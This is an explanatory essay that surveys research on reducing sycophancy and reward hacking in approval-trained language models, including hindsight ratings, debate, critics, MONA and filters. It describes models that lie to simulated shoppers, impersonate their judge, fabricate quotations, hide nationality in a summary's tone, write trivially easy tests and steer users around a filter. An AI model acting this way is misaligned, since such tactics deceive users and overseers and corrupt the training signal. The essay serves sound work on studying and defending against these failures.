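Researchers can test whether approval training causes misleading answers without settling what the model intends. If such answers spread because evaluators overrate them, they should become rarer when evaluators have better information or the optimization is weaker. In one such test, Wen and colleagues retrained their models on correctness alone, and wrong answers then fooled people much less often.

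A more recent test varies only what the training rewards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) trained a model with written rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed a value, such as "self-expression". With a neutral rubric, the model agreed with users inappropriately about 38% of the time. Of 20 values chosen for their strong measured link to sycophancy, 19 raised that rate when emphasized. Among 20 values drawn at random, the effect went both ways. Emphasizing "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, while emphasizing "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision" produced less. So the same kind of training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what it rewards. Because the rewards came from rubrics rather than people's ratings, the experiment provides little evidence about how often optimizing for human approval makes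 a model more sycophantic.

### Ratings given after the outcome

Customers in the simulated shop rated the assistant before they had used what they bought. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tested what happens in a similar shop when customers give the rating later.

A simulated customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. As before, only the assistant can see the products' features, so she questions it before buying one of three products or none. In the ordinary version, she then rates the service. In the hindsight version, she first learns whether the product does what she wanted. Liang and colleagues scored the real outcome separately from her rating. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable product scores −1, and buying a suitable one scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price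 paid. For example, someone who pays $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

Satisfaction rose during training with immediate ratings while the real outcomes got steadily worse, but both improved with hindsight ratings. The team then had 200 people use the finished assistants, half using the version trained on immediate ratings and half using the hindsight version.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
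|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally right after the conversation, so a company comparing them on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. Yet the other assistant left people worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. The study was limited to ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, and participants did not have to live with the products they chose.

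Hindsight can help even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise her expectations by lying. The program that simulates the outcome may make mistakes about televisions, but it doesn't receive the conversation, so the assistant can't cause those mistakes by lying.

The benefit carried over only partly to other tasks. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the model trained with hindsight 0.667. Training with hindsight also requires an outcome that someone can observe or simulate, which is easier for advice about a screen's resolution than for advice about a marriage. It would do little for someone like Alice, who ended up satisfied with the assistant that had undermined her diet.

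### Critics and debates

An evaluator can also get help before giving a verdict. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. In a debate, two copies of a model that had the story argued for different answers. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the person judging could question the model. A tool marked which quotations from the story were genuine. People answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate.

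The researchers also used best-of-N sampling to select the arguments that judges were most likely to find persuasive. AI judges became less accurate as single, unopposed consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because an opponent could expose a false argument. The consultants were assigned a side, however, so the experiment exaggerates how often an ordinary assistant would argue for something false.

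Later studies did not use a hidden story. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement is modest, since guessing between two statements would give 50%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

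AI judges benefited less reliably. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation based on programming and logic puzzles. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, which matters because training reinforces every wrong answer a judge accepts. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

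### Training with an opponent

Those experiments measured how well judges performed, but did not train a model on their verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did train on a judge's verdicts, using a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. No humans judged the solutions, but the researchers could check every answer and so see when the judge's approval did not match correctness.

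Without a critic, accuracy soon peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments written as if they were the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers impersonated the judge in this way. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

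In the debate version, the same policy also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded for the share of verdicts the solver lost. The impersonation did not develop, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because developers can't tell when to stop training on tasks without an answer key.

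In another part of the experiment, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and at first it did. After training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. They also told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution, but after training both groups nitpicked in the same way. In these runs, the reward determined the behaviour almost regardless of the purpose the researchers had written into the prompt.

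Training with debate took more steps, and the critic needed a limit of 150 words. Without one, it wrote at length, exploited the judge's preference for long arguments and won nearly every time. When the team weakened the judge, critics made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrain it. They also tested only mathematics, where a clear objection can settle the matter. A critic may help much less with a question such as whether someone should leave her job.

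### Penalties and several reward models

Developers can also keep the feedback unchanged and limit how hard training optimizes for it. The KL penalty does this, but it slows the good changes along with the bad. Gao and colleagues found that it had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower limit. They rule out every policy that agrees with users' stated views more than the starting model did, then choose the remaining policy closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce. This should preserve as much of the training's other effects as possible. But it protects only against the behaviour the developer thought to measure, and it keeps any excess agreement the starting model had.

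Using several reward models is an older idea. Suppose a developer trains five on the same comparisons and counts only the lowest of their scores. If one model overrates a strange phrase, the phrase doesn't raise the lowest score, because the other four don't overrate it. But if the raters liked flattery, all five models will have learned to score it highly, so flattery will still raise the lowest score.

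*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced over-optimization, especially when the models were pretrained separately, but some exploits survived because every model made similar errors. The method therefore helps to separate two possible causes, because it can remove the accidental errors of a single reward model but not the errors that all of them learned from people. These shared errors matter most for manipulation. The method also takes a lot of compute, because a developer has to run several large models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, in which the reward models share most of their network and differ only in a final layer.

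### Approval of single steps

The horizon is another limit on optimization. Theory predicts that a system learns slow methods of influence only if training credits an early step with later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the effect of removing that credit. Their method, whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what each step is trained to maximize:

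ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later

The model can still take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, for example by giving them all the same expected output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs were bad. When the researchers used MONA with the same feedback, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

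In a second experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same thin finances neutrally for a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, and doubtfully for an English one, whom it should reject. The MONA model did not do this, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

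A third experiment varied how far ahead the agent optimized. In a simple grid world, an agent could push a block in front of a camera and then collect the reward for the same task twice. An agent that optimized one step at a time did the task properly, but agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. This is good evidence that a longer horizon can cause such behaviour, though it comes from a toy setting.

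MONA doesn't prevent a model from misleading people within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix ordinary sycophancy, because a flattering answer wins approval immediately. The model also still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer. Another limitation is that a model can't learn an excellent long-term plan if no overseer would recognize it as good. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider the risks from today's models limited.

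Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer's approval depended on the decision that a separate, unchanging model reached from the summary. The hidden signals came back because that model responded to the summary's tone, so the approval rewarded them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that for very capable future systems, approval should depend on whether a plan seems good in advance, and that developers should deal with sycophancy by other means.

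Both results can be right. Hindsight feedback worked in the shop because the assistant could not change whether a television had 8K resolution. It failed with the loans because the model could affect the outcome in a way the score wrongly rewarded. A chatbot that gives personal advice falls between these cases because the later outcome includes the user's opinion of the advice, which the chatbot may have shaped.

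### Safety data and filters

Companies would probably try simpler remedies first, and Williams and colleagues tried two on their models trained on user feedback. In one, they mixed publicly available safety data, made up of answers that people had marked as better or worse, into every round of training. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. They don't establish why, but a likely reason is that the model could do well on both kinds of data by answering the safety examples well and still encouraging the users who rewarded encouragement.

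The other remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, whatever the user had thought of them. The team tried versions of the filter based on a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

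In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking at all. The filter had access to the failed booking, and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deception. It still missed much of the steering, which can look like ordinary concern about the user's plans.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that among 1,000 conversations, 100 contain a false confirmation, which users rate 9; 100 contain an attempt to steer the user away, which they rate 7; and 800 contain an honest admission of the error, which they rate 3. If the developer trains on the top-rated sixteenth, all 62 conversations contain a false confirmation. If a filter first removes 95% of the false confirmations but only 10% of the steering, 895 conversations remain. The top sixteenth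 of those contains 5 false confirmations, 51 attempts at steering and, as before, no honest admissions.

With the filter in place, training favours replies that please the user and get past the filter. The filter acts as a second evaluator, so training selects for replies that exploit its mistakes as well as the user's, even if the model has no information about the filter. To protect the honest reply, a filter would have to catch nearly every reply that users like better, which is much harder than catching the worst cases.

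In the therapy and political settings, filtering failed differently. The filter removed most of the blatantly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies by training on borderline cases that the filter had classified as harmless.

A critic that learns alongside the policy may be more robust than a fixed filter because it can adapt to new tricks. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using critics that did not learn was no better than using none.

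### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded to the flattering GPT-4o update by restoring the previous version. This undid every change at once, so it could not show which one caused the flattery. In its May 2025 account, the company also said that behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block future launches even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to add an opt-in testing phase for users.

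These changes concern what OpenAI checks before a release and don't specify what it rewards in training. If its 2026 models flatter people less, the new checks may be part of the reason, but so may different training data, rewards or base models.

A release check has one advantage over a training filter because the model isn't trained on the check's verdicts. That advantage shrinks if a company keeps adjusting the model until it passes. Each new version is another sample in a best-of-N search against the check, and after enough attempts, the version that passes may flatter in a way the check misses.
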